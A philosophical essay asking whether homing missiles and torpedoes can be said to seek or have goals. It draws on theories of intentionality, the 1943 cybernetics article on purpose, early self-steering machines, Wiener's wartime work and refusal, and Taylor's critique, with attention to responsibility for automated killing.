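# Do guided weapons have goals? Intentional language, cybernetics, functionalism and responsibility for automated killing

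## What does it mean to say that a missile seeks its target?

A homing weapon is a missile, torpedo or bomb that steers by signals from its target, such as the heat of an aircraft's engine, the noise of a ship's propellers, or the echo of a radar beam that the weapon sends out. Engineers describe these weapons in words otherwise used for hunters, soldiers and animals. They call the sensor in the nose the "seeker" and say that it "searches", "acquires" the target and "locks on". The weapon then "homes", as a pigeon does, and "engages", as troops do. "Target" belongs to this vocabulary too, since a ship becomes a target only when someone or something aims at it.

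Philosophers of mind have long asked whether words like "seek" are literally true of a machine. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding text of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) counted a target-seeking torpedo among the machines that are purposeful in themselves. Judging their claim requires distinctions that ordinary speech ignores, beginning with the different things a speaker may mean by "seek".

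### Three readings of "the missile seeks the ship"

The sentence "the missile seeks the ship" can be read in three ways. On a mental reading, it means that the missile wants to reach the ship, or in some way has the ship in mind, and so is in the same general kind of state as a sailor who is looking for a ship. On a behavioural reading, it describes how the missile moves. The missile turns when the ship turns, and it ends up close to the ship from many different starting positions. On a shorthand reading, the sentence is really about the crew, who want the ship hit and have launched the missile to do it, much as "the letter demands payment" means that the writer of the letter demands payment.

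The behavioural reading can be true when the shorthand reading is false, and vice versa. Suppose a crewman accidentally launches a working missile and it homes on a ship that none of the crew wants to hit. The behavioural reading is true of this missile, but the shorthand reading is false unless it can refer to the designers' general purposes. Now suppose the crew deliberately fire at an enemy ship, but the fins jam and the missile flies straight on. The shorthand reading is true because the crew are using the missile to try to hit the ship, but the behavioural reading is false because the missile's flight does not follow the ship. Neither case shows whether the mental reading is ever true, because a paralysed man can want something he cannot move towards, and a boulder can roll towards a house without wanting anything.

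We can test the behavioural reading with trial shots and the shorthand reading by talking to the crew. There is no agreed test for the mental reading. To devise one, we would first have to say what distinguishes mental states from everything else, and most philosophers who attempt this start from an idea that Franz Brentano revived in 1874.

### Intentionality and intention

Brentano thought that every mental phenomenon has an object. Love, judgment and desire, for example, are always directed at something. He thought that only mental phenomena have this property, and wrote that "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*). Philosophers call the property intentionality, and a state has it if the state is about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the closest synonym.

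Brentano was puzzled that aboutness looks like a relation but does not behave like one. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both must exist, but when someone thinks of a thing, only the thinker must exist. In a 1911 appendix, Brentano doubted that thinking of something is a relation at all and suggested that "quasi-relational" might be the better word.

Intentionality, or aboutness, is easily confused with intention. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the underlying image as a mental bow whose arrows can point at different targets. An intention, in the everyday sense, is a person's plan or resolve to act. Intentions have intentionality, because a plan is always a plan to do something, but so do beliefs, hopes and regrets. A lookout's belief that there is a ship on the horizon is about a ship, though he may intend nothing. Whether any state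 of the missile is about the ship is therefore a separate question from whether the missile intends to hit it, and a yes to the first would leave the second open. This matters in practice because blame and the criminal law commonly depend on intentions, whereas even a harmless daydream is about something.

Few philosophers would now reject the mental reading just because a missile is a physical thing, although Brentano's thesis, taken literally, implies that physical things show no intentionality. Brains are physical too, and anyone who believes that the world is entirely physical has to accept that some physical things have states about other things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly notes. The remaining question is which physical things have such states, and what gives them those states.

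### Two marks of intentional sentences

The phrase "having an object" is too loose to decide hard cases. In the 1950s the American philosophers Roderick Chisholm and W. V. Quine looked instead at sentences that report states of mind. They found that these sentences have logical peculiarities that reports of kicking, eating or sitting lack.

One peculiarity of saying that someone seeks a thing is that it leaves open whether the thing exists. In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm gives the example "Diogenes looked for an honest man", which implies neither that there are honest men nor that there are none. The same is true of its denial. "Diogenes sits in his tub", on the other hand, implies that there is a tub. Chisholm finds the same neutrality in reports that contain a clause, such as "James believes there are tigers in India", which leaves open whether there are any tigers there.

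Quine starts *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) with a related ambiguity. Ernest can hunt lions without being after any particular lion. Quine rephrases "hunt" as "strive to find" and distinguishes two senses. In the relational sense, there is a particular lion, such as an escaped circus animal, that Ernest strives to find. In the notional sense, Ernest strives to bring it about that he finds a lion, and any lion will do. Only the relational sense connects Ernest to an existing animal. Similarly, a man who wants a sloop may want a particular one, or he may simply want to stop being without one.

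The other peculiarity of seeking is that the truth of a statement about it can depend on how the target is described. Ordinarily, a true statement about a thing stays true whatever name one uses for the thing, so whoever kicks Mark Twain kicks Samuel Clemens. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, Lois Lane may be seeking Superman without seeking Clark Kent, because she does not know that they are the same man. Chisholm gives a historical example about knowledge. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command, and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew then that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. Quine calls such contexts "referentially opaque" and counts striving and wishing among them, along with belief. Some philosophers disagree about the Superman example and hold that Lois is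 seeking Clark, however odd it sounds to say so.

Logicians call sentences with these features intensional, with an *s*. Intensionality is a property of sentences, whereas intentionality is supposed to be a property of minds, and the two do not match perfectly. A sports team may need a better coach even if no better coach exists, so "need" shows the mark of existence, but a team's need is not a thought. Statements of natural law do not always stay true when one term is replaced by another that happens to apply to the same things, yet laws of nature are not about anything in Brentano's sense. Conversely, a person who sees the writer Romain Gary also sees Émile Ajar, who was the same man, so if seeing is a mental state with an object, some reports of such states lack the mark of description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the marks are neither necessary nor sufficient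 for intentionality. They are more useful for noticing what a verb commits a speaker to. For instance, a thirsty man who believes that H2O is a rat poison wants water and does not want H2O, but he needs H2O whatever he believes. The question is then whether "seek", when said of a missile, is more like "want" or "need".

Chisholm knew that people talk of machines in this way, and he responded by looking for sentences that say the same thing without intentional language. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" can be replaced with a sentence saying that if you press the keys for 7 and 5, the register will produce a slip marked 12. He likewise reworded a sentence about a weapon "capable of causing the destruction of Boston" as a statement about what would happen to Boston if someone put the weapon in a suitable place. His version of Brentano's thesis is that we can always reword sentences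 about merely physical things in this way, but that we can't do the same for belief, perception and desire unless we invent special terms that nobody needs for describing anything else.

Chisholm argues for the last part by trying to define expectation without intentional language and showing that the attempts fail. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. One might say that he is in a bodily state which meeting her would fulfil and failing to meet her would disrupt, with "fulfil" and "disrupt" defined in terms of reinforcement and shock. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for a stranger, and then nothing in him is fulfilled. To repair the definition, one must add that he takes the woman to be his aunt, and "takes to be" is the kind of phrase the definition was meant to remove. Further repairs bring in what he believes about the station and whether he is looking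 for her. Chisholm did allow that simple expectancies in infants and animals might yield to this kind of treatment, but his argument does not show that everything short of adult human thought can be described as a machine can, without intentional language.

### A steering loop

A description of the missile that uses no mental words would start from negative feedback, the principle behind homing. The device measures the gap between its present state and a reference state, and uses that measurement to reduce the gap. *The Birth of Cybernetics* points out that engineers had relied on this principle long before 1943.

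A toy version needs only subtraction and multiplication. Let *r* be the compass bearing of the ship and *h* the heading of the weapon, both in degrees. The heading error is *e* = *r* − *h*. At each step the device turns through *k* times the error, where *k* is a fixed number that its designers choose. The new heading is *h* + *ke*, so that, if the bearing of the ship stays the same, the new error is *r* − *h* − *ke*, which equals (1 − *k*)*e*. After *n* steps the error is (1 − *k*)ⁿ times what it was at the start. Everything depends on *k*, as one can see by starting with an error of 40 degrees:

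| Value of *k* | Error after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | ignores the error |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | turns smoothly onto the bearing |
| 1.5 | −20 | 10 | −5 | overshoots, by less each time |
| 2 | −40 | 40 | −40 | swings from side to side for ever |
| 2.2 | −48 | 57.6 | −69.1 | swings ever wider |

A minus sign means the device now points to the other side of the ship. The last row is a small model of a failure Rosenblueth and colleagues describe, in which a machine chasing a moving light turns too far, receives a stronger signal to turn back, turns too far again, and finally misses.

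With *k* = 0.5, the error halves at each step whatever its starting size, so an error of 100 degrees goes to 50, 25 and 12.5, and one of −8 goes to −4, −2 and −1. The same happens after a disturbance. If a current pushes the weapon 30 degrees off when the error has come down to 10, the error rises to 40 and then starts halving again. A system that tends to reach or keep a certain state from many starting points, despite disturbances, is goal-directed in at least a minimal sense, though philosophers disagree about whether the full notion requires more. On the behavioural reading, "the missile seeks the ship" means that the missile has this tendency, which can be described without mental terms.

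The reference value, *r*, is the only part of the description that mentions a goal. The rest describes how the device moves, given the difference between *r* and *h*. If we replace *r* with the opposite bearing, the same mechanism with the same *k* carries the weapon directly away from the ship. It is therefore natural, and partly right, to say that the reference value supplies the goal.

Yet *r* is a number, and it takes some interpretation to get from it to the ship. The goal-object is the thing the behaviour is supposed to be directed at (the ship), and the goal-state is the condition the behaviour is supposed to bring about (the ship's being hit). Neither appears in the arithmetic. The loop tends towards a heading error of zero, which leads to a hit only if the weapon also keeps moving forward and the signal comes from a ship. An engineer who calls *r* "the bearing of the ship" is relying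 on knowledge of where the signal comes from and what the weapon is for. The loop with *k* = 2.2 has the same reference value as the loop with *k* = 0.5, but its behaviour never settles. Both devices therefore have a goal if that means having a reference value, but only the one with *k* = 0.5 has a goal if that means tending to reach a certain state.

### Whose purpose, whose meaning

The arithmetic doesn't show whether the goal, if there is one, belongs to the weapon. A purpose is a system's own if it belongs to the system itself, and assigned if the system has it only through its maker or user. A woman looking for her keys has the purpose of finding them, whatever anyone else wants from her, while a hammer is for driving nails only because people make and use hammers for that. Philosophers often call these intrinsic and extrinsic purposes.

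A similar distinction applies to aboutness. A state has original intentionality if it is about something independently of anyone's interpretation or design. A thing has derived intentionality if it is about something because people made it, or use it, to stand for that thing, as a map stands for a coastline. Chisholm quotes the philosopher John Hospers, who compares the meaning of a sentence to the light of the moon, because both come entirely from elsewhere. John Searle calls original intentionality intrinsic. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory of language is based on the idea that the meaning of words derives from the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, arguing that human intentionality is itself a product of natural selection.

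Searle also uses the term "as-if intentionality" for describing a thing as though it had mental states when it has none, as when a sailor says that the sea is angry with him. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle, discusses it alongside intrinsic and derived intentionality. Despite its name, as-if intentionality is not a weak form of intentionality. Any of the three might apply to a missile. Its electrical signals might be about the ship in their own right, or only because engineers built them to track ships, or the talk of seeking might be a figure of speech.

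### Why the answer might matter

A homing weapon steers by signals from its target, and in the simplest case a person has chosen that target before launch. Official definitions roughly describe an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A homing weapon therefore need not be autonomous.

Suppose that a crew fire a missile at a warship, but it homes on a ferry and kills forty passengers. An officer tells the inquiry that the missile "went for the wrong ship". On the shorthand reading this is false, because it would report the wishes of people who never wanted the ferry hit. On the behavioural reading it is true, and the inquiry will want to know how the seeker works and who approved its use near civilian shipping. On the mental reading it suggests that the missile was another party, with aims of its own, between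 the crew and the deaths. That suggestion is more tempting if the weapon was autonomous, because the crew may not have chosen any particular ship. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a wrong seems to call for someone to bear responsibility and no one fairly can. The passengers' families will ask who is responsible for the deaths, and it is far from obvious whether the answer should depend on what, if anything, the missile was seeking.

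## What did the founders of cybernetics claim about the torpedo?

Rosenblueth and colleagues mention the target-seeking torpedo in a single sentence of their 1943 article. They give it as an example of an "intrinsically purposeful" machine, within a classification meant to cover the behaviour of amoebas, cats, people and machines. How much they were claiming for the torpedo depends on how they define purpose and what else they count as purposeful.

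### The classification of behaviour

The article begins with a method for studying any object, living or not, without looking inside it. The observer studies the object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output varies with its input, meaning any outside event that changes the object. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this method behaviouristic. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a stone rolling downhill is behaving. They admit that such a broad term would be useless on its own, so they divide behaviour into narrower classes.

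They first distinguish active from passive behaviour by the source of the energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy of its own output, although it may have stored that energy earlier. Passive behaviour includes that of a thrown object, which gets its energy from the thrower, and that of a soaring bird, which uses energy that stays outside it.

Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. For a torpedo, this could be contact with a ship's hull. The definition therefore involves both a goal-object (the ship) and a goal-state (contact with it).

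Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological", an old philosophical term for explanation by ends, for purposeful behaviour that involves negative feedback, as in the steering loop. Without such feedback, nothing from the goal alters the behaviour once it is under way. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses from its eye would probably not reach its muscles in time to correct the strike.

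Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it concerns only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must also foresee the stone's path, which makes the prediction second-order. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires prediction of a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that rats and dogs may be incapable of third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates them from people.

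| Example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | not purposeful | its designers wanted it to favour no outcome |
| Clock | not purposeful | it runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition |
| Gun | not purposeful in itself | people can fire it at random |
| Striking snake | purposeful, without feedback | the strike is too fast to correct |
| Amoeba following a source | purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | it heads for where the source is |
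| Cat chasing a mouse | purposeful, with feedback, predictive | it heads for where the mouse will be |
| Target-seeking torpedo | purposeful, with feedback, predictive or not according to its design | signals from the target steer it |

The roulette wheel fits the scheme awkwardly. Only active behaviour is divided into purposeful and random, but the wheel should count as passive because a hand supplies its energy. In *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in biology, Nahas (2025) notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener later revised the scheme to allow for purposeful passive behaviour, such as the movement of a compass.

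### Why the torpedo and not the gun

Rosenblueth and colleagues use the clock and the gun to rebut the view that all machines are purposeful. People make machines for purposes, but the purpose need not show in what the machine does. A clockmaker wants the clock to tell the time, but the hands go round without reaching an end point. A gunner may try to hit a particular man or deliberately fire at nothing, and the gun works the same way both times.

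The target affects the torpedo's own behavior. If the ship turns, the signals change and the torpedo turns too. Someone who recorded only the inputs and outputs, and knew nothing about the crew, could discover that the torpedo's path depends on where the ship is. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines. "Intrinsic" here distinguishes what a machine does from what people use it for.

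Taken this way, the claim is close to the behavioural reading of "the missile seeks the ship". It does not imply that the torpedo wants anything, and it is compatible with the fact that engineers built the torpedo to hit ships. It leaves open whether the purpose is also the torpedo's own, as a person's purposes are, a question the philosopher Hans Jonas later disputed with the cyberneticists.

### Interpretation and feedback

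The definition of purpose is hard to reconcile with the word "intrinsic". If behaviour is purposeful when it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, then purpose seems to depend on the observer, and an imaginative observer can find a goal in almost anything. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They concede that their definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keep the concept because they find it useful.

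Rosenblueth and colleagues base their case for the reality of purpose on human action. A man who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to his mouth, but not which muscles will contract or in what order. An experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain can make muscles move, but does not reproduce a voluntary action. They suggest that this is because the experimenter has triggered the output pathways without triggering a purpose. The argument may be a good one about people, but it relies on what people are aware of choosing and on what happens inside the brain, and the behaviouristic method leaves out both. It therefore cannot be extended to a torpedo just from the way the torpedo moves.

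Feedback offers a better way to reconcile the two descriptions. An observer could be entitled to interpret a movement as directed to a goal when signals from the goal correct it. Observers could then be wrong about purpose, and the torpedo would have a purpose but the gun would not. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is inconsistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, then in the same paragraph describes a class of purposeful behaviour that has none.

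Nahas puts this down to an equivocation. A signal from the goal-object may merely start a movement, or it may keep adjusting the movement until the end, and only the second is feedback in the strict sense. This distinction explains the example of the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. It does not explain another example in the same class, a machine set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. No signal from the object ever reaches this machine. Somebody pointed it in the right direction, just as a gunner points a gun, and it is hard to see why the machine should count as purposeful if the gun does not. The contrast between the gun and the torpedo therefore holds only if purpose requires feedback throughout the movement.

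### What "functional" meant in 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast their behaviouristic method with what they call a "functional" one, which examines an object's structure, properties and internal organisation and treats its relations with its surroundings as incidental. The word can easily mislead readers who know later philosophy of mind, where functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and behaviour. Defenders of that theory usually hold that very different materials can play the same role. Functional study in the 1943 sense is nearly the opposite, because it focuses on an object's materials and structure.

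The idea that materials do not matter belongs instead on the behaviouristic side. Nahas quotes a later paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener say that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. The historian Roberto Cordeschi calls this thesis "machine functionalism". But behaviouristic study is not functionalism either, because functionalists allow for internal states that cause one another, and the behaviouristic method does not examine internal states.

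The comparison between torpedoes and animals depends heavily on the choice of method. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that organisms and machines differ deeply in their internal structure. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel, while a television receiver resembles a retina with a single cone that scans the picture very fast. But they find the same broad classes of behaviour in organisms and machines, and report that no characteristic unique to either has appeared so far. A critic could reply that this is to be expected, because their method ignores internal structure, where such a characteristic might be found.

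Rosenblueth and colleagues also use the method to defend teleology. In their view, people had rejected it because they took it to imply a cause that comes after its effect, as if the explosion at the end of the run drew the torpedo towards the ship. But the torpedo corrects its course in response to signals it has already received. They add that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality", which is puzzling, because a torpedo's steering is a causal process. Nahas considers three explanations. They may have been contrasting one-way causation with the circular causation of a feedback loop, or they may have meant that talk of purpose only describes behaviour and does not explain it. He thinks it most likely that they assigned causes to the functional study of a system and purposes to the behaviouristic study of it. On that interpretation, "the torpedo is purposeful" and "the circuit moved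 the rudder" could both be true of the same turn.

### The tremor of cerebellar patients

The article's only biological evidence comes from a failure of feedback. A machine that corrects too strongly swings ever wider, like the toy loop with *k* = 2.2, and misses its goal. Wiener later recalled, in a passage that Nahas quotes, that he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any disease made a patient who tried to pick up a pencil overshoot and then oscillate uncontrollably. Rosenblueth immediately said yes. Doctors called the condition purpose tremor and often found it in patients with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull.

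The article describes such a patient, who shows no obvious disorder at rest. When someone asks him to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets nearer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the likeness to an undamped machine so vivid that they hypothesized that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms involved in purposeful movement.

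Wiener and Bigelow reasoned from machines to a specific kind of failure and asked whether it occurred in people before learning that doctors already knew of a matching one. This makes it more plausible that people use feedback when they reach for things. But it is far from showing what the cerebellum does, because the article contains no measurements of patients, and two systems can oscillate in similar ways for different reasons. Nahas therefore treats the proposal as a hypothesis for neurophysiologists to investigate.

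The tremor is even weaker as evidence about purpose. The patient wants to drink the whole time but has lost the ability to steer his hand. If anything, the case shows that having a purpose is different from controlling one's movements well enough to achieve it. A machine that chases a light and swings past it has the same trouble with control, but that is no reason to think it has a desire like the patient's wish to drink.

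### Thermostats and "for the sake of"

The idea that a machine might behave purposefully predated 1943. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had examined it during the First World War, a few years after Wiener took courses with him as a graduate student. Nahas argues that the cyberneticists' account of purpose continues the work of Perry and his circle, though he calls the evidence of direct influence limited and circumstantial.

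In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry asks what distinguishes purpose from mere tendency. Cooling water tends to freeze and a moving body may tend to come to rest, but neither does so for the sake of the result. He is more interested in systems that compensate for disturbances. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust of wind only because the wind has stopped, whereas a house with a furnace and a thermostat counteracts the disturbance. If an open window lowers the temperature by three degrees, the thermostat starts the furnace, which raises it by three degrees. Perry's formula for such cases is *E* + *R* = *C*, where *E* is the action of the environment, *R* the response and *C* a constant result. He adds that it is accidental that human beings designed the thermostat, because the same mechanism might have arisen in nature. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly look for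 the torpedo's purpose in its performance.

Yet Perry declined to say that the furnace burns for the sake of the temperature. The response depends on the stimulus, and the result merely follows. He argued that we can say something happens because of its result only if the result determines whether it happens. A thermostat fails this test because it would keep the furnace running even if all the heat escaped up the chimney. A homing torpedo seems to fail it too. If a mechanic had connected the rudder backwards, each correction would turn the torpedo further from the ship, and a simple steering loop has no mechanism for switching to the opposite rudder.

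Perry preferred to reserve the language of purpose for adjustment that can be modified. Nahas explains that Perry was thinking of learning, in which an animal tries one action after another while a more lasting propensity determines what counts as success. Perry did not insist on this usage, and he thought it mattered more to distinguish principles than to label them. But the 1943 table does not include his distinction. It lists orders of prediction and does not separate creatures that learn from devices with a fixed rule.

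### The electric dog

Perry's colleague Edwin Holt had illustrated the same ideas with an imaginary swimming creature. In Nahas's summary, it has a light-sensitive spot on each side, each connected to the fin on the opposite side, which is enough to make it swim towards a light. By then, two American specialists in radio control, John Hays Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner, had designed a wheeled machine that did much the same.

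Miessner's *Radiodynamics* (1916) describes the "electric dog" of 1912 as a box about three feet long on three wheels, with two large lenses at the front that looked like eyes. Behind them were two cells of selenium, a substance whose electrical resistance changes with light. Light on either cell switched on the motor. If only one cell was lit, an electromagnet turned the rear wheel until both were equally lit, and the machine then ran straight ahead. It followed a lamp around a room at about three feet per second. When a switch reversed the motor, it backed away from the lamp. Miessner compared the machine to a moth, citing the biologist Jacques Loeb, who explained the moth's flight into a flame by two light-sensitive cells and a reflex.

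According to Cordeschi and Tamburrini's *Intelligent Machines and Warfare*, biologists regarded the early self-directing robots as material models of animal tropisms (automatic movements towards or away from a stimulus), while engineers saw the makings of an "intelligent" torpedo. An operator on shore controlled Hammond's torpedo, and Miessner explains that if an enemy ship interfered by shining a searchlight on it, the dog's mechanism would steer it towards that ship. The mechanism could not distinguish the enemy's searchlight from the one the operator used, so a gyroscope had to keep the light-sensitive cells facing out to sea. Miessner also reports that a Swedish naval officer, Captain K. O. Leon, had applied the principle to torpedoes that steered by the sound coming from a ship's hull.

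People described these simple circuits in extravagant terms. *Electric Dog* (2007) quotes a passage by Cordeschi reporting that in 1915 such a torpedo was said to have "almost superhuman intelligence". A magazine article of the period, *A Torpedo with Eyes*, instead presented the light-directed torpedo as a mechanical projection of one man's will to destroy a ship. Miessner combined the two views. He wrote that the dog might soon become a real "dog of war", with the single purpose to "overtake and slay whatever comes within range of its senses", and that it would do so at its master's will. He did not consider what would happen if something came within range that its master did not want killed.

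### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener came to the subject through air defence. On 20 September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services (quoted in Galison 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He and Bigelow tried to build a device to show anti-aircraft gunners where to aim.

In an interview under the same title, Najafi and Galison (2003) explain that a shell could take up to twenty seconds to reach an aircraft, and an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers two kilometres in that time. The gunners therefore had to aim at a future position, and since pilots swerve, they could not assume the aircraft would fly straight. Wiener's machine tracked an aircraft for some tens of seconds, worked out statistically how it had been moving, and used the pattern to forecast where it would go. Data from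 one pilot were of little use for predicting another. The machine never predicted successfully more than a few seconds ahead, which was too short a time for the guns, but officials who saw those predictions found them uncanny.

The work encouraged Wiener to treat people as parts of control systems. He could not question the enemy pilot, so he modelled the pilot and the aircraft together as a servomechanism, and he described his own side's gunner in the same way, including the gunner's delays. *The Birth of Cybernetics* explains that *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* grew out of this project, in which the error to be reduced was the distance between the aircraft and the exploding shells. Galison goes further and says that Wiener came to think of intention itself as nothing more than self-correcting motion. Wiener would have held that a sailor chased by a guided torpedo makes perfect sense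 when he says that it is trying to get him, whether or not there is a little man inside it. This would reduce the mental reading of such a sentence to the behavioural one.

The predictor gives little support to such a strong conclusion. Galison points out that Wiener's analysis treated an aircraft's rocking from side to side in the same way whether the pilot, a design flaw or a regular gust of wind caused it. That was sensible, because a shell has to meet the aircraft whatever the cause. But a method that predicts movements in the same way whether or not they are intended does not capture what is distinctive about an intention.

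### Wiener's refusal

After the war, a research scientist working on controlled missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) told the man that the paper belonged to the government and that he was free to request it there, but that Wiener would not help him.

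To Wiener, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information is not necessarily innocent. He argued that, under the conditions of the time, spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use it, and that scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He thought that in practice guided missiles could serve only "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and would do nothing to protect civilians at home. He concluded that if he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, he had to accept "a serious responsibility" for deciding to whom he disclosed his ideas.

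Some of this is open to dispute, especially the claim that guided missiles have no other practical use. But Wiener's argument about responsibility requires only that a scientist can foresee that others will probably use his work to kill people whom he thinks it wrong to kill. He had called a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful four years earlier, but he did not suggest that a missile's purposes reduced the responsibility of the people who design, order or fire it. He did not place all of the responsibility on himself either, since he also spoke of "irresponsible militarists" who might misuse his work. He acknowledged that his refusal was largely a formality, because a determined person could obtain the paper anyway. He still said that he did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in such hands, and he drew the letter to the attention of other scientists so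 that they could decide for themselves how to answer similar requests.

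## What is a torpedo seeking when there is no ship?

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that to attain a goal, "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct the behavior". A goal in this sense is something in the surroundings that gives off signals, such as a ship with noisy propellers. But a crew may launch a homing torpedo into water that a convoy left an hour ago. The torpedo follows its search pattern, detects nothing, and sinks when its battery is flat. Either its goal was a ship that never sent it a signal, contrary to their requirement, or it had no goal, in which case whether it was purposeful depended on whether a ship happened to be near.

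### Correlation with what?

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticised the 1943 article after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) brought its ideas to a wide public. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) argued that the article's definitions were too loose. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a still object is behaving when others move around it. The article describes a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with something else, but it does not define "correlation". Taylor took the word to mean only that two things stand in some relation.

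Read like that, the definition covers almost anything that moves under its own power and then stops. Suppose a driverless car with a jammed throttle runs along a straight road until it runs out of petrol beside a lamp post. The car supplied its own energy, and it ends in a definite spatial relation to the lamp post. An observer could interpret its journey as directed to the lamp post, but nobody would believe that. Requiring feedback would exclude the car, because no signal from the lamp post steered it. But this requirement makes the problem of the empty sea worse, because a torpedo can't receive feedback from a ship that isn't there.

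People often pursue things that are not there. A knight can spend his life seeking the Holy Grail even if there is no Grail, and then he never stands in any spatial relation to it. People also work towards states that do not exist yet. A woman building a boat cannot receive signals from the finished boat.

The second kind of case is less damaging to the cyberneticists than the first. A thermostat needs no signals from the room's future temperature, because it measures the present temperature and compares it with a setting. Similarly, a torpedo's signals come from the goal-object (the ship), not from the goal-state (the ship's being hit), which lies in the future. The phrase "signals from the goal" does not distinguish the two. Feedback is possible before the goal-state is realised, but a missing goal-object is still an obstacle to it.

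### The ship or its destruction

Separating them raises the question of which goal-state the torpedo is directed at. It might be contact with the hull, the explosion, the sinking of the ship, or the enemy's loss of its cargo. In a successful attack, all of these happen in turn. Taylor had suggested in his first paper that it is hard to identify the goal of any inanimate behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

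Feedback partly answers the question. Until the torpedo reaches the hull, it corrects its course if the ship turns. After the explosion it corrects nothing, even if the ship stays afloat. Destruction is therefore the crew's goal, and there is little reason to ascribe it to the steering mechanism. A system that inspected the damage and launched a second torpedo if the ship was still afloat would be different, because its feedback would extend to the sinking. But looking at feedback only rules out goals that lie beyond the end of the steering. It does not help us choose between contact with the hull, closeness to the source of the noise, and a heading error of zero, because the torpedo's corrections serve all three equally well when everything works.

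### The reply, and Taylor's own account

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) remark that Taylor seems to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper, and complain that he has not explained what he means by purpose. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they describe a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

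For the man in the road, there may be no difference between a driver and an automatic car, since he has to jump the same way in either case. But the example works so well partly because the man is there. Suppose he left town yesterday. A driver who searches the streets for him is still trying to run him down, and we can say so because of what the driver wants. The automatic car is driving around with its sensors on. It may still have the man as its goal, but it no longer makes the movements that made this seem obvious.

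Rosenblueth and Wiener did not think that a machine's purpose had to match its designer's. According to Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, they pointed out that someone might design a weapon which, contrary to his intentions, is organised so as to kill innocent people. They also conceded that passive behaviour, such as a compass needle's, can be purposeful. The needle supplies no energy of its own, but if you push it aside it swings back and settles. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom wherever you release it, and it is hard to see why the needle should count as purposeful and the marble not. In 1917, Perry had tried to distinguish purpose from mere tendencies of this kind.

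In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the two men had clarified their view. He noted that Perry had discussed virtually the same thesis more than thirty years earlier. He also cited a 1914 article by Stevenson Smith that describes many self-correcting systems, calls what they do auto-adjustment, and never mentions purpose. Smith's article suggests that one can fully describe such systems without the word.

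Taylor accepted the complaint about his silence, but denied that it had weakened his criticisms, and offered his own account. He held that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires something still in the future, believes that behaving in a certain way will help to bring it about, and behaves in that way. This explains the knight's quest, because a man can desire the Grail and believe that riding east will lead him to it, whether or not it exists. The agent does not have to reach the goal, or even come near it. Taylor added that we may have to watch other people to find out their purposes, but that an agent does not have to observe his own behaviour to learn what he is trying to do.

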